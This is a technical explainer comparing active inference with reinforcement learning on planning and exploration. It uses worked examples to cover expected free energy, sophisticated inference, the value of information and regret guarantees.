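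Subtracting H[s′ | s, a], the uncertainty about the next state, turns the cross-entropy into the divergence called risk in active inference. The penalty for ambiguity adds H[o | s, θ], the noise in an observation when both the state and the parameters θ are known. The credit for novelty is H[o | s] − H[o | s, θ], the part of the uncertainty about an observation that comes from not knowing the parameters. Subtracting this credit adds H[o | s, θ] a second time, which is why the last row of the table has a 2.

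| Kind of planning | Terms added to F | Safe | Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | None | 1.26 | 1.46 | Safe 55% of the time |
| Expected reward | H[a \| s] | 1.26 | 1.46 | Safe |
| Risk-minimising | H[a \| s] − H[s′ \| s, a] | 1.26 | 0.77 | Risky |
| Expected free energy | H[a \| s] − H[s′ \| s, a] + 2H[o \| s, θ] − H[o \| s] | 1.26 | 1.27 | Safe, narrowly |

The last three columns apply the scheme to the gamble with the faulty screen, which swaps 2 and 0 one time in five. They use β = 1, preferences over the actual rewards, and a coin with fixed odds. Lower scores are better. The agent knows how often the screen errs, so there is no novelty, and the last row adds only the 0.50 nats of ambiguity. The choice changes from safe to risky when varied outcomes lower the risky option's score, and changes back when the screen's unreliability raises it.

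Here too, the result depends on whether the coin's odds are fixed. Nuijten and colleagues equate the second row with maximising expected reward in their main text, but note in their appendix that terms for the dynamics and their entropy remain beside the cross-entropy. Together, these terms are the penalty for changing the coin's odds. They cancel if the odds are fixed, and otherwise the second row gives the risk-seeking agent from the previous table.

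The scheme makes clear what a designer adds to ordinary inference to get active inference. The earlier paper by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries added "epistemic priors", extra factors in the model that make informative actions and states more probable. A prior is normally set before inference, but these depend on the beliefs that the inference produces. When they are written as entropies, they no longer look like priors, and it is clear that they change the objective.

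Nuijten and colleagues still have to handle the circular dependence, so they introduce an auxiliary distribution for each entropy term and update these distributions together with the agent's beliefs. Because some terms are penalties and others are credits, improving one part can undo progress in another. The algorithm therefore moves only part of the way towards each new estimate, and nobody has proved that it always converges. In their grid-world tests, the full set of terms performed best.

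### Uncertainty about the world itself

A coin toss is uncertain even to someone who knows everything about the coin. An agent may also be uncertain about something fixed, such as whether a particular dock works, which one attempt can settle permanently. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the usual form of control as inference ignores this second kind of uncertainty. It replaces an unknown reward with its average and plans as if that average were known.

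In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among many actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, which the agent considers equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with enough rounds ahead tries the second action once, keeps it if it gives 2 and otherwise returns to the first. Compared with always taking the first action, this gains L over L rounds if the second action is good and loses 3 if it is bad, so with even odds it is worthwhile when there are more than three rounds.

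Control as inference gives the second action its average reward of 0. With ten actions and β = 1, the agent picks it about 4 per cent of the time. At β = 5 the figure is below 0.1 per cent, so sharper preferences make the discovery less likely, as does having more alternatives.

O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best action from the start. The lowest possible average regret in this problem is 1.5. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, has a regret of 2. For control as inference, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions, even with the best β.

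Their remedy, K-learning, brings back the exponential average but applies it to the agent's uncertainty about an action's value. At β = 1, the second action scores ln(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁻²) = 1.32, more than the first action's 1. This is the same kind of optimism that misled the gambler, but it helps here because the agent learns something from trying the action that it can use in every later round, whereas the result of one fair toss doesn't help predict the next. K-learning's regret in this problem is at most 2.2.

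The difference is larger when the agent must take many correct steps before it learns anything. In DeepSea, a test problem on a square grid, the agent drops one row at each step and finds the reward only if it moves right every time. Each move right also carries a small penalty, which discourages an agent that hasn't yet found the reward. With 20 rows, random moves succeed about once in a million episodes. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that K-learning and Thompson sampling still performed well as the grid grew, both with tables and with neural networks, while soft Q-learning, a standard control-as-inference method, did not.

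In their view, the original reinforcement learning problem was already one of inference, provided the agent also works out what its future actions would teach it. That calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps, so practical agents need a shortcut. The novelty term in expected free energy and K-learning's bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried are two such shortcuts.

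## Planning ahead: fixed action sequences or decisions that wait for observations

The value of an action depends on what the agent does next, so a planner has to assume something about its own later choices. An open-loop planner assumes it will carry out a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whereas a closed-loop planner assumes it will choose each action after observing the result of the previous one. Reinforcement learning normally uses closed-loop planning. Active inference usually relied on fixed sequences until a closed-loop version appeared in 2020.

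Suppose an agent has two moves to win a game. Its first move is A or B. A takes it to place x or place y with equal chance, and the agent can see which. It then wins only if it goes left at x or right at y. If it chooses B, it wins with probability 0.6 whatever it does next.

### Bellman's recursion and backward induction

Bellman's recursion defines the value of a state at time t as the most reward the agent can expect from there on:

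V_t(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + V_{t+1}(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and all values after the last step are zero. Each value depends only on the values one step later, so the agent can calculate them all by working backward from the last step, a method called backward induction.

Suppose a win in the game gives a reward of 1. At x, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, so x has a value of 1. At y the directions are reversed, so y also has a value of 1. The place that B leads to has a value of 0.6. One step earlier, A is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and B is worth 0.6, so the agent takes A and wins every time.

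The result is a policy because it contains a move for x and another for y, although the agent will need only one of them. Da Costa and colleagues trace backward induction to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. They call a policy Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward from any state at any time. They prove that backward induction produces such a policy in any finite MDP, and that every Bellman optimal policy satisfies the equations of backward induction. A planner whose choice in some state violates those equations is therefore not Bellman optimal.

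### Choosing among complete sequences

The standard active inference procedure starts from a list of plans. The agent predicts the consequences of each plan and computes its expected free energy G. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, making each one proportional to exp(−G). Finally, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action:

P(a) ∝ Σ exp(−G(plan)), over the plans that begin with a

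It takes the action with the highest total, observes the result and runs the procedure again.

The game has four plans. "A, then left" wins only if the agent lands at x, and "A, then right" wins only if it lands at y, so each wins half the time. Both plans that begin with B win with probability 0.6. An open-loop planner therefore chooses B, although an agent that chose A and saw where it landed before choosing left or right would win every time.

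Replanning after each observation does not solve the problem, because the agent scored A as if it had to commit beforehand, and so never reaches x, where it would see that going left wins. If B won only 45 per cent of the time, the same agent would take A, expecting to win half the time, and would then win every time by replanning. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a short route where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A traveller who must choose the passage before setting out may sensibly prefer a longer, safer road, but one who can choose on arrival should take the short route.

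These comparisons rank plans only by their chance of winning, which is correct when β is very large. At smaller values, the entropy of the outcomes also matters. If the agent sums a separate divergence for each step, "A, then left" has 0.69 nats of entropy from the uncertainty about x and y and another 0.69 nats from the uncertainty about winning, while B has only 0.67 nats in total. The open-loop planner would then choose A at any β below about 7. A is the right move, but the planner chooses it because its outcomes are more varied, without foreseeing that it could react to them.

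Adding up the probabilities of plans can also mislead an agent when outcomes are certain. In the earlier example, one room has ten buttons worth 1 each, and the other has one button worth 2 and nine worth nothing, so ten plans start in each room. At β = 1, the totals are proportional to 10e = 27.2 for the first room and e² + 9 = 16.4 for the second. The agent enters the first room because its ten fairly good plans have a higher total probability than the second room's one excellent plan and nine worthless ones. It switches to the second room when β exceeds ln 9, as the maximum-entropy agent did. Da Costa and colleagues say this method departs from backward induction because the total includes courses of action that a good planner would never follow.

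Their Theorem 15 states that the standard scheme is Bellman optimal for an agent that plans one step ahead. It assumes that the agent sees the state and knows the transition probabilities, and that its preferences come from rewards with β growing without limit. The result extends to POMDPs if the agent's beliefs are exact. With only one step, the agent has no later decision to make, so minimising expected free energy in this limit also maximises expected reward. The guarantee does not extend to two or more steps, as the game above shows.

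The scheme can still plan well over many steps. If the agent knows the state and each action has only one possible result, it can predict everything it will observe, so some fixed sequence is as good as the best policy. When β is large enough, the best sequences dominate the total and the agent starts on one of them. Closed-loop planning helps when the agent will later observe something it cannot predict now. Wei proves that, for every belief and action, a closed-loop planner's expected reward is at least as high as an open-loop planner's.

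### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, replaced the list of plans with a recursion. The name comes from economics, where "sophistication" refers to having beliefs about one's own or other people's beliefs. Before acting, the agent considers what it would believe afterwards as well as what would happen. When the agent can see the state, the score is

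G(a | s) = KL[Q(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)] + E[G(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is the action the agent would take on reaching s′. The first term scores the next state and the second is the average score of everything after it. With hidden states, the first term also includes ambiguity, and the recursion runs over beliefs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each available action, the agent predicts the next hidden states and the observations they would produce, and scores the action's risk and ambiguity.
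2. It sets aside actions that this score makes improbable, and observations that it is unlikely to receive. Friston and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1/16 for both.
3. For each remaining observation, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the belief it would then hold.
4. It repeats these steps from each imagined belief until it reaches the planning horizon.
5. Working back towards the present, it averages the scores of the later actions, weighting them with a softmax, then averages over the observations and adds the result to the score of the earlier action.

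In the game, the branch for A divides into x and y. Going left scores better at x and going right at y, so the value of A counts a win in both places. The softmax in the last step lowers that value. At β = 1, it gives the winning move a probability of only 0.73, so the agent values A as if it won 73 per cent of the time. Da Costa and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent always expects to take the best later action. The two versions converge as β grows.

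According to their Theorem 16, this version is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps, under the same assumptions as Theorem 15, because the recursion turns into backward induction. The agent again breaks ties in favour of varied future states. When states are hidden, the result again requires exact inference, which the practical algorithm generally gives up to reduce computation. Da Costa and colleagues still expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks where the aim is reward. The theorem does not quantify this advantage, which disappears at large β when the agent can see the state and every action has a certain result.

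The recursion also corrects a fault in the step-by-step score for fixed plans, which appears at ordinary values of β. When the gambler with the risky action kept the same outcome for a second step, that score counted the entropy of one coin toss twice. The recursive score counts it once because its second step starts from a known outcome.

Friston and colleagues note that their recursion resembles Bellman's but say that it operates on beliefs rather than states. This contrast holds only for MDPs, because in a POMDP reinforcement learning also applies Bellman's recursion to beliefs. They acknowledge that sophisticated inference becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning as β grows without limit. At finite β, both methods plan in a closed loop but score possible futures differently.

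A fair comparison should therefore give both approaches the same kind of plan, either a fixed sequence or a policy that responds to observations. Friston and colleagues describe a gambling machine with three arms, one that increases the player's winnings, one that reduces them and one that only reveals which is which. The player cannot switch after choosing either of the first two. They argue that this game confounds an agent that relies on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of fixed sequences, but the policy "look, then pull the winning arm" has a higher expected payoff, and backward induction over beliefs finds it. In their account, the standard active inference agent also looks first, because its objective rewards gaining information. The sophisticated agent makes the same choice with more confidence, because it also predicts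 that looking will lead to a win.

### The Reactivity Maze

In their paper on epistemic priors, Nuijten and colleagues tested planners in a maze where the agent must respond to random outcomes. The maze has five locations in a ring, and the agent can move zero to four places around it. One of two locations is the goal, and the agent can find out which only by visiting a separate cue. When it leaves the cue, it is placed at a random location on the ring.

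A knob with settings from 0 to 4 controls how reliable the agent's moves are. At 4, every move works. At lower settings, the agent may fall into a "safe sink" that it can never leave. If the knob is at 4 when the episode ends, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere on the ring. Ending on the ring with a lower setting gives −0.33, and ending in the sink gives 0.33.

With the knob at 4, a fixed move made after visiting the cue reaches the goal from only one of the five locations. A plan that fixes this move in advance therefore has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, much worse than the sink. A policy that chooses the move after seeing where the agent has landed earns 1.

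Nuijten and colleagues ran 200 episodes, and Nuijten and de Vries later ran 100 more in nearly the same maze. The "variational" planners in the table gradually optimise a joint probability distribution over future states and actions, without building a tree.

| Planner | Reached goal, first test | Visited cue, first test | Reached goal, second test | Visited cue, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
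| Standard active inference (fixed sequences) | 61% | 66% | 12% | 55% |
| Sophisticated inference | 94% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Variational, with credit for information | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Same, but later actions cannot depend on later states | Not tested | Not tested | 1% | 100% |
| Variational, with the planning correction but no credit for information | 17% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

In the first test, the standard planner sometimes visited the cue because expected free energy favours actions that provide information. After a visit, it replanned using what it had learned and usually reached the goal. It ended in the sink in 21 per cent of episodes. Sophisticated inference always visited the cue, as expected of a planner that predicts how it will respond to what it observes.

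The second test added the planner in the fourth row to find out what makes sophisticated inference work. This planner has the same objective as the planner in the third row, but the probabilities it chooses for its later actions can't depend on the states it might reach. It always visited the cue but almost never reached the goal. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from combining credit for information with actions that depend on future states, and that a tree search is only one way to combine them. The results for the third row support this conclusion, since that planner uses no tree search and did as well as sophisticated inference.

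The 1 per cent figure is harder to interpret. After leaving the cue, the agent knows its own location and the goal's. If the knob is still at 4, one fixed move will take the agent to the goal, so an open-loop planner that replans should succeed. Being unable to plan reactions in advance can explain why an agent avoids the cue, but not why it fails after visiting it. The standard planner's fall from 61 to 12 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the published rules of the two mazes differ only in a slightly smaller penalty for visiting the cue. The planners' settings probably account for part of both results. The high scores in the second and third rows changed little between the tests, so they are firmer evidence than the size of the gap.

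### The cost of looking ahead

Closed-loop planning can require far more computation. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) compares how the computation required by three planning methods grows with the number of states S, actions A and steps T. The last column applies its formulas to a fully observed problem with 100 states, 8 actions and 15 steps.

| Method | Growth | Evaluations |
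|---|---|---|
| List of fixed plans | S × Aᵀ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sophisticated inference, full tree | (S × A)ᵀ | 3.5 × 10⁴³ |
| Dynamic programming | S × A × T | 12,000 |

The figure for the full tree assumes that any state can follow any action. If every move has one certain result, the tree has only 8¹⁵ (35 trillion) branches, the same as the number of plans. Planning over short horizons is also more practical than Paul and colleagues suggest. For two steps in a grid with 100 states and four actions, their formula gives 160,000 evaluations, which an ordinary computer can handle, although they describe this case as already impractical.

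Pruning the tree saves computation but can remove important branches. The corridor robot's wheels jam on one trip in twenty, which is below the 1/16 threshold, so the robot would count the jam when scoring its next step but would never consider what to do afterwards. Paul and colleagues warn that a pruned search may miss preferred outcomes deep in the tree, especially if the agent prefers only the final goal. In their example of a goal eight steps away, such an agent cannot tell good moves from bad until it plans all eight steps. If its preferences rise towards the goal, it needs to plan only half as far.

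Da Costa and colleagues describe a safer way to prune a list of fixed plans. The agent stops evaluating a plan when its running total is well above the lowest total found so far. In a fully observed world, each step adds a divergence, which is never negative, so the plan's total cannot later drop to that lowest total.

Monte Carlo tree search explores promising actions more deeply than others. On each pass, the planner follows actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, samples their outcomes from the model, adds a new branch and updates the average scores along the path. Da Costa and colleagues count *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) and *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) among the works that apply this kind of selective search to active inference.

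Dynamic programming avoids the tree. Many branches pass through the same state at the same time, and a tree repeats the calculation on each of them. Paul and colleagues use backward induction, with expected free energy in place of reward. They fill in a table of expected free energies, starting from the last step, so they score each combination of state, action and time once. Each entry may require an average over 100 next states, but the total is only about 1.2 million operations.

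The table is harder to use when states are hidden, because exact planning would need an entry for every possible belief. Paul and colleagues' version for POMDPs instead has an entry for each observation. A corridor robot using it would choose the same action after reading "left" twice as after reading "right" and then "left", although the charger is on the left with probability 0.94 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The recursive scheme's optimality therefore doesn't carry over to this shortcut when the last observation leaves out important information.

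Another remedy is to plan at more than one level. If the agent divides 15 steps into three legs of five and chooses among eight destinations for each leg, it has 8³ = 512 routes to compare. It must then compare 3 × 8⁵, or about 98,000, plans to find the moves within the legs, whereas planning all 15 steps at once would involve 35 trillion. The saving depends on good intermediate destinations, since the best path may not pass through any of them. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* builds its levels from successor representations, which record how often an agent can expect to visit each state in the future.

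Variational planners can save computation by storing a separate probability table for each time step instead of the full joint distribution. In a small T-maze with a horizon of four steps, Nuijten and colleagues needed 180,256 numbers to represent the joint distribution. That number grows exponentially with the horizon, while the total size of the separate tables grows linearly.

They used the smaller representation in DoorKey, a grid with two rooms where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a three-by-three area. Their software for standard and sophisticated inference has to list every state and observation, so it could not run on this task. Their planner looked 20 steps ahead and succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. A version that gave no credit for information did equally well, and one that also lacked the planning correction succeeded in only 4 episodes.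 The test supports their way of representing policies, but it does not show that a separate information bonus is needed.

An agent can also learn a policy in advance, by training a neural network to choose an action from the current state or belief. The actor in Dreamer works this way, and active inference researchers have trained similar networks. Such a policy is closed-loop, because its action depends on what the agent has just observed. Choosing an action takes little computation, since most of the work is done during training, but the network may choose badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. Some systems therefore combine a learned policy with planning, as MuZero does when it uses its policy to guide a tree search.

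## When to gather information before acting

A closed-loop planner that scores plans only by reward may still give up some reward to make an observation, because it can foresee making a better choice afterwards. Expected free energy adds credit for the information itself. Whether that credit improves decisions depends on how the agent plans and how much it still has to learn about its world.

### What an observation is worth

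In a belief MDP, whose states are the agent's possible beliefs, the reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the present belief b. For each observation o that might follow, the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out the belief b′ it would then hold. Bellman's recursion becomes

V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) }

Bayes' rule gives exactly one new belief for each possible observation, so the next belief is random only because the observation is. Researchers call the policy that solves the recursion over beliefs Bayes optimal.

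An observation has value in this recursion only if it might change what the agent does. Ronald Howard made the idea precise in 1966 for a single decision. Suppose a clairvoyant offers to reveal the true state. The value of that information is the most reward the decision maker should give up to hear it, which is the expected reward of choosing after the answer minus the expected reward of choosing now. Wei uses a later extension to observations that reveal the state only in part:

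value of an observation = Σ P(o) max over a of Σ b(s | o)R(s, a) − max over a of Σ b(s)R(s, a)

This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it observes. It is zero if the same action would be best after every possible observation. The corridor robot's second beacon reading had no value in this sense, although it carried 0.13 nats of information.

### Two boxes and a look

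Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth r, each box is equally likely to hold it, and the agent may open only one. The agent can first look to find out where the prize is, but looking reduces its reward by c. Opening a box without looking has an expected reward of r/2, and looking first gives r − c. A belief planner therefore looks first when c is less than r/2, the value of the look by Howard's measure.

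A reward maximiser that plans with fixed sequences of actions never looks before opening a box, because "look, then open the left box" has an expected reward of r/2 − c, which is always less than the r/2 from opening the left box straight away.

A planner that scores fixed action sequences by expected free energy credits the look with ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and deducts βc nats for it. The rest of the score is the same with or without the look, since both plans have an even chance of the prize. The planner therefore looks when βc is below 0.693, whatever the prize is worth.

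| Prize | Most that a look is worth | Most this planner will pay, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.69 |

The planner can look when the prize is too small to justify it, and fail to look when the prize is large enough. If the prize is worth 0.5 and looking deducts 0.6, the planner looks and ends up with −0.1, when opening a box at once would have given it 0.25 on average. If the prize is worth 10 and looking deducts 1, it opens a box at once and gets 5 on average, when looking first would have given it 9. Changing β changes the largest deduction the planner will accept for a look, but that limit still doesn't depend on the prize.

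The planner looks before opening a box only because it counts the same information twice. Opening a box also reveals where the prize was. When the planner scores opening a box after a look, it still gives each box a probability of 0.5, because its forecast leaves out what it would learn from the look. It therefore credits the look with 0.693 nats and the opening with another 0.693. If it counted the information once, looking first and opening a box immediately would get the same credit for information, and looking first would never be the better plan.

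Closed-loop planning removes the double counting because, after a look, the agent knows where the prize is and learns nothing new by opening the box. Looking first scores 0.693 + β(r − c) and opening at once scores 0.693 + βr/2. The information terms cancel, so an agent that expects to take the best later action looks first when c is below r/2, as a reward maximiser does.

### Wei's comparison with the best possible policy

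Wei asks how much reward an expected free energy agent loses compared with a Bayes-optimal one. Both agents know the transition and observation probabilities, do exact inference and have the same rewards. Wei rewrites expected free energy as a belief MDP that differs from the usual kind in its reward, which is the expected log-preference plus the information gain, and in its dynamics, which Wei calls open-loop. The next belief is the forecast Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), without any observation, so the agent plans as if it would learn nothing along the way.

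The analysis also includes a naive planner, which has the same open-loop dynamics but gets no credit for information. Both planners may update their beliefs while they act, but neither foresees doing so. Their main handicap is therefore that they overlook the benefit of future observations, and Wei proves a limit on how large that benefit can be at any one step:

benefit ≤ R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2 × information gain)

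Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. An observation that carries no information therefore has no value, but carrying a lot of information doesn't guarantee any value. For the two boxes, the single-decision version of this limit is r × √(2 × 0.693) = 1.18r, more than twice the look's true value of r/2.

The main theorem sets limits on the total reward each planner loses:

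loss of naive planner ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (k + 1)γR_max I/(1 − γ)²

loss of expected free energy planner ≤ the same amount − (k + 1)I/(1 − γ)

I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. ε measures how much lower the naive planner rates that policy's actions than its own choices. k is an upper bound on how many times more often either planner reaches a given belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does. The term with (1 − γ)² is the loss from overlooking future observations. The credit for information reduces this term, but only slightly over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the reduction is about 1 per cent.

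The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The designer must set the preferences so that, on average, an observation raises expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. The expected free energy planner must also rate the Bayes-optimal policy's actions as close to its own choices as the naive planner does, or closer. Wei considers this second assumption reasonable because credit for information encourages behaviour like the Bayes-optimal policy's, but it assumes part of what a sceptic would want proved.

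The most restrictive assumption is that every action these policies take yields at least 2 nats. The proof needs it to replace √(2x) with x, which is valid only when x is 2 or more. The look in the two-box problem yields 0.693 nats, so the theorem does not cover it. For the theorem to apply, a look would have to pick out one of at least eight equally likely boxes, and each of the agent's later actions would also have to yield at least 2 nats. Wei acknowledges that in many POMDPs the value of information falls to zero within a few steps.

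The theorem also compares upper limits on the losses, not the losses themselves, so it doesn't prove that credit for information helps. In the two-box problem, the credit can help or hurt. When the prize is 10 and a look costs 0.5, it raises the planner's reward from 5 to 9.5. When the prize is 0.5 and a look costs 0.6, the naive planner already behaves optimally, and the credit makes the agent worse off. Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, but how good the approximation is depends on the stakes.

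### How credit for information can distract an agent

Wei attributes the risk of distraction to how information gain varies with belief. Suppose the agent in the two-box problem already has some evidence about where the prize is.

| Probability of the likelier box | Value of a look | Information from a look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5r | 0.69 nats |
| 0.8 | 0.2r | 0.50 nats |
| 0.95 | 0.05r | 0.20 nats |

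At a probability of 0.95, looking adds only a tenth as much expected reward as it does at even odds, but it still provides more than a quarter as much information. An agent that values information by the nat will therefore tend to keep checking for too long. It will also give up reward to learn facts that have no bearing on its reward. For example, if its model includes the colour of a wall behind a curtain, red or blue with equal probability, it will give up to 0.69/β of reward to open the curtain.

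Closed-loop planning does not remove this problem, because the information terms cancel only when every course of action reveals the same amount of information. With three boxes, looking yields ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but opening one box yields only 0.64 nats, since an empty box leaves two possibilities. A reward maximiser looks when c is below 2r/3, while a closed-loop planner using expected free energy looks when c is below 2r/3 + 0.46/β. At β = 1 and with a prize worth r = 0.3, the second planner looks whenever c is below 0.66, more than twice the value of the prize. Wei points out that sophisticated inference, the closed-loop version, already contains the Bayes-optimal calculation, so its information term no longer makes up for a missing part of that calculation.

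Sharper preferences reduce the distraction, because the credit for information has a weight of 1/β relative to reward. This works for a closed-loop planner, which becomes Bayes optimal in the limit. But a planner with fixed action sequences looks only because of this credit, so sharper preferences remove its incentive to look. At β = 10, it will give up at most 0.07 in reward to look, even if the prize is worth 1,000.

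Another remedy is found in active sensing, a related family of problems in which the agent's reward depends on how certain its belief is after an observation, not on how much the observation changed it. Wei expects such an agent to be less easily distracted. In the earlier gamble with an accurate screen, for example, it would get no extra credit for the risky action, because it would be certain of the outcome after either action.

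### Why active inference keeps the credit

Many active inference researchers would not accept expected reward as the only standard. Nuijten and colleagues describe information gain as an objective in its own right, and Wei notes that the theory's proponents derive expected free energy from physics and information geometry rather than decision theory. On that view, an agent that gives up more reward to gather information than it can expect to gain by using it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

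A more practical defence is that agents can rarely calculate the Bayes-optimal policy. In *EUBRL* (2025), Ma and Lee note that this is typical when an agent must also learn how its world works, since each new experience changes its belief. An agent can calculate information gain one step at a time, so using it as a substitute for looking far ahead needs less computation.

Some other shortcuts do miss the value of information. One popular method, QMDP, assumes that the agent will know the state from the next step onwards. If the agent with two boxes could also wait without penalty, and discounted the future only slightly, QMDP would make it wait forever, even though waiting would never reveal the state. POMDP researchers have long added special rules to prevent this. Wei describes a 1996 robot navigation system by Cassandra and colleagues that pursued its goal when it was fairly sure of its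 position and otherwise chose actions to reduce the entropy of its belief.

Giving actions credit for the information they provide is therefore one of several ways to approximate exact planning. A fair test compares it with the other approximations that reinforcement learning researchers use.

### How reinforcement learners explore

Suppose the corridor robot has two docks and is learning how reliable they are. Dock A has worked on 12 of 20 visits and dock B on 1 of 2. A robot that always chose the dock with the better record would go to A and might never discover whether B is better.

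The simplest remedy is random exploration. A robot using the epsilon-greedy rule might pick a dock at random on one trip in ten and otherwise go to the dock with the better record. It would keep visiting B on 5 per cent of its trips even after thousands of visits had shown B to be worse. Ma and Lee note that random methods often fall short when rewards are rare or many steps away, because the agent has to find a whole sequence of correct actions by chance.

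Optimistic methods add a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. If the bonus is 1/√n after n visits, dock A scores 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82 and dock B scores 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21, so the robot goes to B. If B keeps working half the time, its score falls below A's after ten visits and the robot returns to A. A related method, Bayes-UCB, scores each dock by a high quantile of the robot's belief about it. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version that uses the 1 − 1/t quantile on trip t, which here gives about 0.76 for A and 0.87 for B.

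In Thompson sampling, the robot draws a possible success rate for each dock from its belief and goes to the dock with the higher draw. In the standard algorithm, the belief after S successes and F failures is a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. This gives Beta(13, 9) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B, so the robot goes to B 37 per cent of the time. As it learns more, the draws vary less and it settles on the better dock.

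In posterior sampling for multi-step problems, the agent draws a new MDP at the start of each episode. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its regret grows no faster than √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. No algorithm can guarantee a slower rate. Since regret grows with √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The result holds for any prior, but the regret is averaged over worlds drawn from that prior. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, point out that nobody has proved a worst-case limit on the regret of the unmodified method.

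Optimism and Thompson sampling both neglect actions whose only benefit is information, because they learn by trying actions that might turn out best. In the two-box problem, a Thompson sampler draws a world in which the prize is in a particular box, and in that world looking first has no benefit. An optimist assumes that the box it opens will be the right one, so it doesn't look either.

Boone and colleagues address part of this by separating the decision to explore from the choice of how to explore. Their agent draws one model per episode and finds its best policy. If that policy would also be optimal in the model estimated from the data, the agent acts on the estimated model. Otherwise it spends the episode on a separate exploration policy, which a designer can choose for the information it gathers. They prove that regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes if the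 true MDP has a single best policy. Their agent doesn't yet choose the exploration policy itself.

Bayes-adaptive planning handles informative actions correctly because it is belief planning applied to an unknown MDP. A robot planning this way would try dock B if it had hundreds of trips ahead, but on its last trip it would go to dock A, since it could no longer use anything it learned about B. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track who brakes a few times at first to find out how slippery it is. The driver loses time in the first race but saves more later.

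Since exact Bayes-adaptive planning is so expensive, some reinforcement learning researchers also give credit for reducing uncertainty. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines rewards of this kind as functions of the agent's belief. Ma and Lee replace part of the ordinary reward instead of adding to it. If u is a measure of uncertainty scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their agent receives

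(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × credit for uncertainty

When the agent knows little, its reward estimates are unreliable, so it gives them little weight. As it learns, it gives reward more weight. Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, the long-run regret of this method is within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate.

### Regret when an agent explores for information

Several optimistic methods have comparable guarantees, but until 2026 expected free energy had few for agents that had to learn about their world. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a simpler kind of problem, with no states to move between. The agent looks for the best input to an unknown smooth function, such as the best temperature for a chemical reaction. It chooses the input that maximises information gain times a curiosity weight, minus the expected shortfall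 from the best result.

Their guarantee requires a weight high enough that, for at least one input, the weight times the information gained is at least the expected shortfall. If one input has an expected shortfall of 2 and yields 0.5 nats, and another has a shortfall of 0.3 and yields 0.1 nats, the weight must be at least 3, which is enough for the second input. Their limit on regret rises with the largest weight the agent uses, since an overly curious agent keeps running experiments it doesn't need. The required weight can rise as information becomes scarce, so a weight that is adequate at the start may later be too low.

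*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows why this matters in an MDP. An agent needs a bonus large enough to make up for underestimating a good action. After 25 visits to a dock that works 70 per cent of the time, the robot's estimate is typically off by about 0.09, and one more visit gives about 0.02 nats of information about the dock's reliability. After 2,500 visits, these figures are 0.009 and 0.0002. The error shrinks tenfold and the information a hundredfold, so no fixed conversion rate from nats to reward can keep the bonus in proportion to the error.

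An agent that credits information at a fixed rate can therefore permanently abandon the best action. If that action happens to give poor results early on, its estimated value falls below that of an alternative, and the credit for information is too small to make the agent try it again and correct the estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states and two actions where this happens with probability at least 1/24, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

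They find two other causes of steadily growing regret. An agent that chooses actions with a softmax at a fixed β keeps taking bad ones at a constant rate, however much it learns. An agent whose objective favours high entropy in the states it reaches may also prefer a worse action with more varied results, even if it knows every probability and reward. The gambler made this kind of choice by taking the risky action at β = 1.

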